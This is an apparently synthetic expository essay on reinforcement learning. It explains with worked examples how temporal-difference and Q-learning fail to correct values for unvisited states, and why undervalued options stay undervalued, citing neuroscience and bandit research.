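# Why a fixed reward signal cannot correct values for outcomes never experienced

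## How reward trains learned values

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from reward and punishment. The term refers to both a branch of computer science that builds programs that learn this way and a family of theories about how animals and people do it. In both, the learner estimates how good things are, acts on those estimates, and corrects them when events turn out better or worse than expected. But it can only correct estimates about things that happen. A person also has some idea how good an untasted fruit or an unfamiliar road would be, and that idea has to come from a source other than reward, whether resemblance to known things, memory, imagination, or circuits present at birth.

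A state is everything about a learner's situation that affects what happens next. The reward function is a fixed rule that scores what actually happens, and the reward signal is the score it gives at a particular moment. In a machine, a programmer writes the rule. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses the example of the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward function checks for checkmate and returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. That rule doesn't include the value of a bishop, so the program had to learn it from games.

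An animal receives no ready-made reward signal from the outside world. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that the taste of an apple reaches the brain as one sensation among others, so the animal itself has to work out what it is worth. Evolution solved part of this problem by making some stimuli innately rewarding or punishing. Rolls, in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, puts the number of these innate rewards and punishers at around a hundred. They include sweetness, which is rewarding when the body is short of energy, and bitterness, which is punishing and can indicate poison.

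A motivational state is a bodily condition, such as hunger or thirst, that changes how rewarding an outcome is. Juechems and Summerfield include these states in the definition of reward. In the model they favour, the body has target levels for water, energy and so on, and reward is the amount by which an event brings the animal closer to them. A drink therefore gives a thirsty animal a large reward and a fully hydrated one none. The rule is fixed in that ordinary learning does not change it, but the reward it produces depends on the state of the body. Calling the rule fixed is a slight simplification. Chen and Macosko note that innate drives change in strength at puberty, and Juechems and Summerfield think people acquire new targets during life, such as a career.

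A learned value is the learner's current estimate of the future reward that follows from a state or an action. Reward and value can differ. Queuing outside a good restaurant is mildly unpleasant, but it has a high value because it leads to a good meal. The learner's policy, its way of choosing actions, mostly favours the option with the highest estimated value. A policy that always did so could permanently miss better options, so designers of learning programs usually add exploration, in which the program occasionally tries an action whose value is uncertain or currently looks low.

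### The update rule

The standard rule for correcting learned values is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto set out in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on the field. Each time the learner moves from one state to the next, it adjusts its value for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state just left, s′ is the state that followed it, and r is the reward received on the way. V(s) is the learned value of s, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value the learner expected. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error added to V(s).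 The rule needs a starting value for every state, which the designer may choose arbitrarily.

A person new to a town walks down a street, finds a bakery and eats a pastry worth 10 units of reward, which ends the episode. Both places start with a value of 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first morning, the walk from the street to the bakery brings no reward and leads to a place with a value of 0, so the error is 0 and the street's value stays at 0. The pastry then brings 10 where the person expected 0, so the error is 10 and the bakery's value rises by half of that, to 5.

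On the second morning, the error on reaching the bakery is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the street's value to 2.25 before the person eats a second pastry. At the counter, the error is 10 − 5 = 5, and the bakery's value rises to 7.5. The table shows the next two mornings, with the bakery sold out on the last.

| Morning | Error on reaching the bakery | New value of the street | Error at the counter | New value of the bakery |
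|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 (sold out) | 3.38 | 6.19 | −8.75 | 4.38 |

With a pastry every morning, the values would have settled at 10 for the bakery and 9 for the street, and the errors would have shrunk to zero. On the fourth morning, the street's value rose even though there was no pastry, because its update used the bakery's old estimate. The missing pastry will lower the street's value only on a fifth walk.

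Temporal-difference learning uses later estimates to correct earlier ones, so it can learn before the final outcome is known. Sutton and Barto describe a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive and, 25 minutes later, is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. Temporal-difference learning moves the original estimate from 30 towards 50 straight away, while a method that needs the final result could change nothing until the commuter got home. But a mistaken estimate for a later state also spreads to the states that lead to it.

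### Where the parts sit in the brain

Chen and Macosko place the reward function in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, all deep in the brain, and the learning in the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Their main evidence is indirect and comes from counting cell types. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that the learning regions consist of many copies of a fairly small set of cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a great variety of specialised ones, as one would expect if each circuit there served a particular need. More direct support comes from experiments in rodents, where stimulating specific groups of cells in these deep regions can produce thirst, itch or nausea. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain in much the same way in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

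Researchers usually look for learned values in the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex, and in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In one brain-imaging study that Juechems and Summerfield review, people acquired assets that kept earning or losing them money, and activity in the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the expected value of those assets.

Dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release, appears to carry much of the prediction error. This idea became famous in 1997, when Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons recorded in macaques behaved like the bracketed term in the update rule (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue that predicted one. They did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less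 when an expected reward failed to come, as in the example of the sold-out bakery.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, asked whether the wiring between the striatum and the dopamine neurons could do the subtraction. Mice smelled an odour, and on three quarters of the trials the researchers then used pulses of light, in place of a natural reward, to stimulate dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. With training, dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour and to dip when the stimulation did not follow. Both effects were small, about 5 percent of the response to an unexpected drop of water. A class of striatal neurons also developed a lasting response to the odour, which looks like a learned value. When the researchers drove those neurons directly in untrained mice, dopamine release roughly followed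 changes in their activity rather than its level, as the update rule requires.

The mapping is still disputed, especially for dopamine. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) judge the original account "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge it more sharply in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught mice that a tone meant sugar water, leaving either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. The mice with 600-second gaps learned in an average of 8.8 trials and those with 60-second gaps in 94, so the total training time was about the same. The update rule doesn't predict this, though one could reproduce it by choosing a different α for each gap.

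Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which a reward triggers learning about the cues that came before it. An experiment by Qian and colleagues seemed to favour a prediction-error account instead. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends Burke's model by arguing that mice may group together different cues for the same reward. Both accounts concern how the brain assigns credit for rewards that arrive, and in neither does a reward correct the value of an outcome the animal has never experienced.

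### Stored values and computed values

Dudhabhate and Costa also describe evidence that dopamine supports learning without reward, such as learning which event follows which. With this kind of knowledge, a learner can do more than look up a stored value, which is a number left over from earlier updates. It can also compute a value on the spot by running a model of the world forward and adding up the rewards the model predicts. Researchers call learning without such a model "model-free" and learning with one "model-based".

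Suppose a neighbour mentions that the bakery will stay shut all week. The street's stored value remains at 6.19 and will fall only when the person walks there and finds the bakery shut. A person who looks ahead stays at home. But looking ahead takes work, and Juechems and Summerfield observe that a school student who chose a career this way would have to search an impossibly large number of futures.

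Brains seem to mix the two methods. Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based predictions for dopamine*, review findings that model-based computation influences the dopamine response itself. For example, Dudhabhate and Costa cite a finding that the dopamine response to a particular reward drops immediately when experimenters make that reward less desirable, without the slow retraining that a stored value would need.

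To plan ahead, a learner needs a way to score the outcomes it imagines. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a learner that cannot query its reward function about hypothetical events and can only observe the rewards for real ones. It has to learn to predict reward from past cases and use that prediction when it imagines an outcome. The prediction may be wrong, as when someone expects to be bored by a film the second time but enjoys it more.

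This limit is assumed for one kind of learner. A chess program doesn't have it, because it holds the rules and can check an imagined position for checkmate. Byrnes suggests that brains can partly avoid it too. Once the learned part of the brain recognises that a plan involves eating, the brainstem and hypothalamus can score that thought against the body's current needs.

### Four senses of "never experienced"

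People use "never experienced" for several situations, which leave different gaps in what the learner knows. The mildest is a new cue for a known outcome. On holiday in another city, the bakery's customer passes a shop that sells the same pastries but has a name in a foreign language. The customer has plenty of experience with the pastries and lacks only the knowledge that this shop sells them.

An untried route can also lead to a known outcome. Back home, an alley behind the church may come out beside the bakery. The customer knows the bakery's value but has no stored value for turning into the alley. A customer with a decent mental map of the town can compute that value, but one who relies only on stored values has to guess or try the alley.

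In other cases the outcome is familiar but the motivational state is new. For example, a person who has only drunk water at meals and in comfort may finish a first long run in the heat. Water will now produce a different reward, and no earlier glass provided a sample of it. An animal that runs short of salt for the first time is in the same position.

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, traced part of the mechanism behind such shifts in mice. They activated hypothalamic neurons that produce hunger and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The response to ordinary chow rose steeply and the response to cocaine fell. With no food present, activating the neurons did not raise the overall level of dopamine. Hunger therefore increased the response to food in particular, rather than making everything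 more rewarding.

The last case is a wholly new outcome, such as a first taste of durian. The learner has never had a reward from the thing itself, by any route or in any bodily state, and a map of the town cannot supply that experience. Bacharach and colleagues also tested a small version of this case by giving mice chocolate-flavoured pellets they had never tried, again with the hunger neurons switched on. The dopamine response was modest at first and much larger once the mice had experience of the food. The most likely explanation is that hunger amplifies a value the animal has already learned, and a strange food has little value to amplify. However, the first response was not zero, and some of it may have come from the pellets' resemblance to food the mice already knew.

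## Why an unvisited state gets no correction

A person who has never tasted durian still has some idea of how good it would be, and years of eating other fruit will not show whether that idea is right. This is because the prediction error in the update rule contains r, the reward the learner received, and a learner receives a reward only in a state it visits. A state it never visits therefore produces no prediction error of its own. Two sets of learned values that are the same for every visited state fit the learner's evidence equally well, however much they differ for the other states.

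### Two corridors

Suppose a learner chooses between two corridors, A and B, in each episode. Corridor A ends in a reward of 1 and corridor B in a reward of 5, and the episode ends there. The learner does not know these rewards and starts with estimates of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. Its step size α is 0.5, and it always takes the corridor with the higher estimate.

On the first morning the learner walks down A and receives 1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the learner adds half of that to A's value, raising it to 0.75. On the second morning the error is 0.25 and the value rises to 0.875. Over the following weeks it approaches 1. The value of B is still 0.2, because the learner has never had a reward from B to compare with its estimate.

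If B's reward is changed to 10 or −5, the learner still takes A, receives 1, and updates its estimates exactly as before. Even if the reward function is perfectly accurate about B, it can't correct this learner's estimate of B, because the learner never takes B.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a separate value for each pair of a state and an action, such as "at the fork, take B". Under the update rule in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992), the value of the pair that the learner has just tried moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and every other pair keeps its old value.

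*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) formalizes this ambiguity for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward for the one it picked. It defines a decoy as a rival reward function that matches the true one on some inferior option and makes that option look best. In the corridors, the true function gives 1 for A and 5 for B, so a function that gives 1 for A and 0.2 for B is a decoy. Under either function, the learner would walk down A every morning and receive 1, and no number of walks down A could show it which function was producing its rewards.

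They prove that whenever a decoy exists, a learner that always takes the best-looking option has some chance of staying on the inferior one forever. This holds even if it begins with one sample of every option, because rewards in their problems are noisy and a single sample can be misleading. So one visit to B would not always be enough. But the chance may be very small, and their theorem does not establish how often learners get stuck in practice.

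### When the corridors share features

The learner above keeps a table with one entry per corridor. That is impractical for a brain or a large program, which has to compute values from features that many states share. Experience in one state then changes the values of other states with the same features.

Suppose both corridors are in the same building and only B has a carpet. The weight w1 is the learner's estimate of what a corridor in this building is worth, and w2 is what it thinks a carpet adds:

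V(A) = w1

V(B) = w1 + w2

With w1 = 0.5 and w2 = −0.3, the estimates start at 0.5 and 0.2 as before. After each walk, the learner changes the weights of the features that were present, in proportion to the prediction error. A has no carpet, so a walk down A changes only w1.

| Walks down A | A, separate entries | B, separate entries | A, shared features | B, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
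| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.575 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |

B's estimate has risen to 0.7 without a single visit. If B's reward is really 5, the estimate has improved from 4.8 too low to 4.3 too low. But if the reward is −5, the learner makes the same changes and its estimate goes from 5.2 too high to 5.7 too high. The estimate rose because of an assumption in the choice of features that whatever makes A better than expected makes B better too. That may well be sensible for corridors in one building, but the learner has received no reward from B to test it.

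The gap between the two estimates stays at 0.3, so this learner never enters B, but with different features it might. Suppose the building counted double for B, so that V(B) = 2w1 + w2, and w2 started at −0.8. The estimates would again begin at 0.5 and 0.2. After two walks down A, w1 would be 0.875 and V(B) would be 0.95, so on the third morning the learner would take B. From then on, reward would correct its estimate of B. Generalisation can lead a learner to the evidence it lacks, but this learner would have entered B on the same morning even if the reward there were −5.

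Slivkins and colleagues find that shared features are seldom enough for the learner to work out the value of an option it hasn't tried, even though they leave it with fewer unknowns. When reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, decoys exist for almost all problems. Shared features can be enough when the features of each option vary from one occasion to the next. If someone laid a carpet in A for a few days and the learner walked down it, the reward there would be 5, of which the building accounts for 1. The learner could then work out that a carpet adds 4 and that B is worth 5, without entering B.

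Slivkins and colleagues prove that enough variation of this kind in every option removes all the decoys, and the variations can be small. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the learner knows only that similar options have similar rewards, decoys are again typical.

### The condition for convergence

Watkins and Dayan prove that the values learned by Q-learning converge, with probability 1, to the correct ones, meaning the most discounted reward the learner can expect after each action in each state. The conditions of the proof show how much experience this takes. They assume that rewards are bounded and that every state-action pair has its own table entry. The step sizes must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

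They say the most important condition is that the learner try every action in every state infinitely often. They accept that this is a strong condition, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when rewards and transitions are random. After any finite number of trials, bad luck can make the best action look poor, and correcting that takes further trials.

Their proof uses an imaginary card game, which also shows what happens to a pair the learner never tries. Each card records one of the learner's experiences, and the cards are stacked in order with the latest on top. The bottom card lists the starting values. To find the value of a pair, a player goes down the stack to the first card that records it and flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on that card and continues from the next state, using only the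 cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another card with the same pair. If there are none left, the player takes the pair's starting value from the bottom card.

The learned value equals the average payout of this game under the best play. After two walks down A, one of the two cards pays 1 with probability 0.75, and the search reaches the bottom card, which pays 0.5, with probability 0.25. The average is 0.875, as before. After ten walks, the starting guess has a weight of less than one thousandth. B has no cards above the bottom one, so every search ends there and the starting guess of 0.2 keeps all of its weight.

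In theory, the condition is easy to satisfy. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) shows that a learner with some chance of trying any given state-action pair in each episode will try every pair infinitely often as the number of episodes goes to infinity. Occasional random actions can provide that chance. But the paper also notes that in practice learning stops after a finite number of episodes, once the values seem to have settled.

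A learner may almost never visit a state that it could reach in principle. Suppose it picks the less favoured of two actions 5 percent of the time, and must do so ten times in a row to reach a certain state. It will get there about once in ten trillion episodes. Better exploration would help here, but not always. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) includes an example in which every policy takes exponentially long to get from the first state to the last.

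Even when every state is easy to reach, there can be too many to visit. Thirty yes-or-no features define more than a billion states, and a learner that saw a new one every second would need 34 years to see them all. Animals also face actions that they cannot repeat, such as stepping off a high cliff, which would probably kill them.

Theorists have relaxed the condition in two main ways. One is to let experience of a state also count for nearby states, which is unavoidable in a continuous world, where the exact same state may never recur. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* assumes only that the learner keeps returning to every region of the states its behaviour covers, and that every action has some chance of being tried there. This relies on the same assumption as the shared-feature example, that experience in one state is a guide to another.

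The other way is to pool the experience of several learners. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) allows each learner to cover only part of the world, provided at least one of them tries each pair. A second learner that preferred B could therefore supply the samples the first one lacks, but pooling would not help if all of them preferred A.

### How errors reach visited states

So far, the mistake has affected only the value of B. But the update rule uses the estimated value of the next state, so a mistake about a state the learner never visits can also distort the values of states it visits often.

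Suppose the learner reaches the fork through a lobby that has no reward in it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Q-learning bases the lobby's value on whichever action at the fork has the highest estimate, whether or not the learner has ever tried it. With A estimated at 1 and B at 0.2, the lobby's value settles at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With the right value for B, it would settle at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The learner crosses the lobby every morning, and its prediction error there is zero. The value of 0.9 correctly predicts what this learner will keep getting, but it is far too low as an estimate of the best the learner could get, which is what Q-learning is supposed to estimate.

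An estimate can be wrong even as a forecast of the learner's own rewards. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of both states is 0. The learner's data contain the step from the first state to the second but nothing that happens afterwards. Suppose the learner values the first state at 9 and the second at 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction error for the recorded step is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so nothing in the data corrects either value. Values of 90 and 100 would also give an error of 0.

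Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the data leave out a step that the policy would later take, infinitely many wrong sets of values produce no error on the remaining steps. This result is stronger than the one for the corridors because the values of visited states can be wrong too.

Reversing their example shows that an update can also make a correct value wrong. If the first state starts with the correct value of 0 and the second with a wrong value of −10, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. With α at 0.5, the next update lowers the first state's value from 0 to −4.5, and further visits move it towards −9.

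Something similar happens in larger problems. Fujimoto and colleagues predicted rewards for a simulated humanoid robot using a method that directly minimises the mismatch between successive estimates. They trained it first on data from the policy whose value they wanted, then on data from increasingly random versions of that policy. Between the first dataset and the most random one, the average squared mismatch fell from 1.11 to 0.07, while the error in the values rose from 6 to 63 percent of the average true value.

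More visits do not reliably correct a borrowed error either. In bandit problems, overestimates tend to correct themselves because the learner picks the overrated option, gets less than it expected, and lowers its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback and shows that it can fail once the learner relies on borrowed estimates.

One illustration is a tree of seven states with rewards only at the ends of the branches. Every episode starts at the root, so the root gets the most updates, while each end gets few. The root is therefore repeatedly updated towards values that are still wrong. The states also share features, so a bad update to one state can make another state's correct value wrong.

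In a small simulated problem, Kumar and colleagues found long stretches of training in which errors tended to grow in the states the policy visited more often. In a comparable bandit problem, more visits were associated with shrinking errors until the values settled. Missing data cannot explain the difference, because the researchers gave the algorithm every possible transition and varied only the weight of each one.

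In the tree, updating the ends first and working back to the root avoids most of the trouble. Kumar and colleagues built an approximate version of this method that estimates how wrong the borrowed values are and reweights the data accordingly. On robotic manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50 percent higher than a standard algorithm's. But reweighting can't help the corridor learner with B, because the learner has no experience from B to reweight.

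### Limits of the argument

The value of an unvisited state can still be correct. A designer might have started B at 5 by luck or good judgement, and the learner would then have taken B on the first morning and found its estimate confirmed. But the learner cannot use reward to check its estimate of a state until it visits that state.

Generalisation can also be accurate. On the same humanoid task, Fujimoto and colleagues tried a second method, which keeps the borrowed estimates fixed while it fits new values to them, then repeats the process. Even with the most random data, its error was only 10 percent of the average true value. They explain that a round of fitting improves the worst estimate in the data if the borrowed values are already accurate enough, which depends on generalisation when states are missing from the data. But the researchers could not measure the method's accuracy from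 the training data, so they had to run the policy in the simulator and add up the rewards.

Prior knowledge can make a visit unnecessary. Slivkins and colleagues give the example of two options whose average rewards add up to a known total. If the corridor learner knew that the total was 6, it could infer from a reward of 1 at A that B gives 5, which would rule out the decoy with rewards of 1 and 0.2. The reward from A would then help correct the learner's value for B, but only in combination with the total, which the learner did not get from walking down A.

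The argument also weakens when the learner can observe more than its own reward. Slivkins and colleagues extend their analysis to learners that receive other information along with each reward. A decoy then has to match the true world in everything the learner observes while taking the inferior option. If A has a window onto the end of B, a world where B's reward is 5 may look different from one where it is 0.2, and the decoy then fails. A description from someone who has been down B could also reveal the difference.

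A learner still needs a way to turn what it sees or hears into a value. The one with a table of two numbers could look through the window every morning and keep its estimate of 0.2, because its update rule uses only rewards and the values of the states it enters.

Imagination is a more doubtful source of correction. Byrnes points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a learner that must score imagined events with its own predictions can still find that two of its estimates conflict and change one to match the other. But consistent estimates can be wrong. If the learner predicts a reward of 0.2 at the end of B, an imagined walk there will agree with its existing value.

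The argument would fail at an earlier step if a thought alone could trigger a reward. Byrnes suggests this happens when someone short of salt thinks of eating a salty cracker, in which case the reward would arrive before the person had eaten anything.

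## Why undervalued options stay undervalued

The corridor learner undervalued B because it started with a bad guess, but a learner that starts with a correct value can also come to undervalue an option through bad luck. Suppose a customer chooses every morning between a bakery and a café. The bakery's pastries are worth 16 on good days and 4 on bad days, which are equally likely, so they average 10. The café's are always worth 8, and the customer knows this. The customer starts with the correct value of 10 for the bakery, updates it with a step size of 0.5, and always goes to the place with the higher estimated value.

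If the first pastry is bad, the bakery's value drops to 7 and the customer switches to the café permanently. If it is good, the value rises to 13, which is too high, but the customer keeps coming back and later pastries correct it. After a good first pastry, it takes two bad ones in a row to push the value below 8, which eventually happens. Half of customers leave after one visit, and the average is four visits. All of them end up at the café, the worse option, still undervaluing the bakery.

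Jerker Denrell and James March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Learners keep choosing the options they overrate, and so discover the mistake, but they drop the ones they underrate. The effect depends on the learner being able to act on its estimates. A program that learns from recorded data can't try out the actions it overrates, so its errors tend to be overestimates instead.

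Slower learning gives an option more chances. With a step size of 0.1, the customer would leave that early only if the first four pastries were all bad. *Predator or provider?* describes a similar effect in a model of wild animals learning whether people are dangerous. If any people in the model were dangerous, animals that gave more weight to their latest encounter were more likely to end up avoiding everyone. Once they avoided people completely, they could not learn to stay.

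### An average that comes out too low

Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this bias appears even when the learner samples an option less after a poor start instead of abandoning it completely. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it can't fill its posts.

In his model, an option gives normally distributed rewards with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. In the first period, the learner takes k samples and averages them. If the average is above a threshold c, the learner takes h more samples in the second period, and otherwise it takes l more. It then averages all the rewards from both periods, giving each the same weight. The expected value of this final average is:

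E[final average] = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

The result is negative whenever h is larger than l, even though the true mean is 0. Denrell gives an example with two samples in the first period, then ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is not. With σ = 1 and c = 0, the formula gives −0.141.

The table shows where this number comes from. Half of the learners start with a positive average, and the mean of those averages is 0.564. The other half start equally far below zero. In both groups, the later samples have an expected value of 0, so they tend to move the average back towards the true value, but ten samples move it much further than one.

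| First average | Mean first average | Further samples | Weight of the first two samples | Mean final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.564 | 10 | 2/12 | 0.094 |
| Negative | −0.564 | 1 | 2/3 | −0.376 |

The mean of 0.094 and −0.376 is −0.141. Denrell also reports that 58.7 percent of the final averages are negative. That figure probably comes from a simulation, since an exact calculation gives 58.5 percent. About 37 percent of the learners who start above zero end below it, while only 20 percent of those who start below zero end above it.

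The bias grows with the variability of the rewards. With σ = 5, the expected average falls to −0.705. A learner that samples this way therefore tends to undervalue variable options more than steady ones, and will look risk-averse even if it doesn't dislike risk itself. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter that reviews this research, applies the idea to risk aversion and mistrust. Someone who wrongly thinks a stranger is dishonest won't lend the stranger money, and so won't learn that the stranger would have repaid it.

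Denrell proves that the result holds for any distribution of rewards, not just the normal distribution. The final average is too low in expectation if the learner takes more samples the better the first ones were, and too high if it takes fewer. For instance, a doctor who repeated only the blood tests with alarmingly low readings would get an average that was too high.

He also proves the same result for a learner whose estimate starts at the correct value and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. The temporal-difference rule does this when an episode ends with the reward, so the bias applies to learned values as well as to averages.

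### Learners that make no mistakes

One possible explanation for the bias is that the learner ignores sample size, even though an average of three samples deserves less trust than an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner accounts for this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over how good the option might be, and updating it by the rules of probability. A small sample therefore moves its belief less than a large one.

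Denrell shows that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average, in the sense that the mean of their final beliefs equals the prior mean. This is because a Bayesian learner that expected its next samples to lower its belief would already have lowered it. But he also proves that if the prior and the rewards are both normally distributed, and learners take more samples after a good start, more than half of them end with a belief below the prior mean.

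Suppose the true means of different options vary around 0 with a variance of 1, and the rewards from each option vary around its true mean with the same variance. As before, the learners take two samples and then either ten more or one more. About 53 percent of them end with a belief below 0, even though they know that half of all options are better than that. The beliefs above 0 are about 15 percent further from it on average, because a belief based on twelve samples can move further from the prior than one based on three, so the average belief is still 0.

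These learners follow a sampling rule that may not be a good one. In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild asked what would happen under the best possible rule. He imagined a shopkeeper who can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each, which is a two-armed bandit problem. The shopkeeper follows the policy that maximizes expected profit, with future profit discounted. Rothschild proved that the shopkeeper will eventually settle on one price for good, and that there is some chance it will be the less profitable one.

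A simpler example, in which the learner already knows one option, shows why it can be right to stop. A café is worth 3 a day. A new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, each meal is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, averaging 5. If it is bad, every meal is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

After two meals worth 0, the probability that the restaurant is good has fallen from one half to one fifth. A third meal there has an expected worth of 1, and the learner would give up a certain 3 at the café, so the expected loss is 2. There is a one in ten chance that the meal is worth 10, which would prove that the restaurant is good. The learner could then get 2 more a day than at the café from the next day on, which is worth 18 today after discounting. A one in ten chance of 18 is worth 1.8. Since this is less than the expected loss, the learner goes back to the café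 and never tries the restaurant again.

A good restaurant serves two such meals in a row a quarter of the time, so a quarter of the learners who try a good restaurant give it up permanently. A more patient learner makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would allow six bad meals before giving up, and would abandon only one good restaurant in 64. But as long as the learner discounts the future at all, the chance of this mistake does not reach zero.

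The learner in this example could keep trying both places forever, as Watkins and Dayan's guarantee requires, but it would get less reward on average. Accurate values are useful to it only insofar as they help it get reward.

### Beans and bees

Psychologists have studied the effect in people with games that give feedback only for the options a player chooses. *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) used a game called *BeanFest*, in which imaginary beans varied in shape, from circular to oblong, and in number of speckles, from one to ten. The combination of shape and speckles determined whether selecting a bean had a good or bad outcome. A player who passed up a bean learned nothing about it.

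Fazio and colleagues found that players learned the bad beans better than the good ones. We would expect this if people avoid what they underrate, since a player who mistakes a bad bean for a good one will eat it and discover the mistake. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues used a neural network in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* to explore the idea that false negative beliefs should outlast false positive ones. Fazio and colleagues also found that players generalised more strongly from bad beans than from good ones when they judged new beans. Wrongly judging one kind of bean to be bad could therefore put players off similar beans they had never tried.

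Generalisation can create a lasting mistake even when rewards are not random. Rich and Gureckis point out in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015) that earlier research on the hot stove effect mostly concerned a single option with random rewards. In *The limits of learning* (2018), they study "learning traps", false beliefs that persist despite extensive experience.

Their participants played beekeepers who saw one cartoon bee at a time and chose to approach or avoid it. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point and approaching a dangerous one lost 3, while avoiding a bee had no effect on the score. The bees varied in four features with two versions each. Two of the features determined whether a bee was dangerous, and only one of their four combinations was, so three quarters of the bees were friendly. The outcomes for each kind of bee never changed.

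Suppose only bees with both six legs and spots are dangerous. A player who has lost points on a few of them may conclude that all six-legged bees are dangerous. The table shows the consequences of this belief.

| Bee | Points if approached | Player who looks only at legs | Player who knows the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs, striped | +1 | Approaches | Approaches |
| Two legs, spotted | +1 | Approaches | Approaches |
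| Six legs, striped | +1 | Avoids | Approaches |
| Six legs, spotted | −3 | Avoids | Avoids |

The player who looks only at legs earns 8 points instead of 12 from every 16 bees. But this player never loses a point, and every bee they approach turns out as expected. The one-feature rule is what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, since it matches the true rule on everything the player tries.

Occasionally testing a six-legged bee may not expose the mistake. Half of these bees earn 1 point and half lose 3, so their average is −1. A player who tries some of them without noticing the stripes and spots will have good reason to keep avoiding them all.

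*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) summarises the original results. When players got feedback only on the bees they approached (contingent feedback), fewer than 25 percent learned the two-feature rule. When they also got feedback on the bees they avoided (full feedback), most learned it. Both groups could see the same features, so the rule was not too difficult.

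*Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three features and 456 participants. It also varied the order of the first 24 bees. In one version, participants met dangerous bees before they had seen one of the friendly kinds, which made a single feature look sufficient. In another, they met every friendly kind first. The table gives the rules participants followed in a final round without feedback.

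| Feedback | Order of the first bees | Two-feature rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random | 72% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| Full | Dangerous bees early | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Full | All friendly kinds first | 83.8% | 3.7% | 12.5% |
| Contingent | Random | 48% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
| Contingent | Dangerous bees early | 40% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Contingent | All friendly kinds first | 54% | 28.9% | 17.1% |

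The misleading order raised the share of people in the trap from 21.3 to 42.7 percent with contingent feedback, but made little difference with full feedback. An unlucky start does lasting damage mainly when the learner's own choices determine what it sees afterwards.

The trap also cost people money. With contingent feedback, participants who mostly used the two-feature rule finished with an average of 123 points, while those who mostly used a one-feature rule averaged 98. Everyone started with 50 points, each worth a penny.

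### Children and adults

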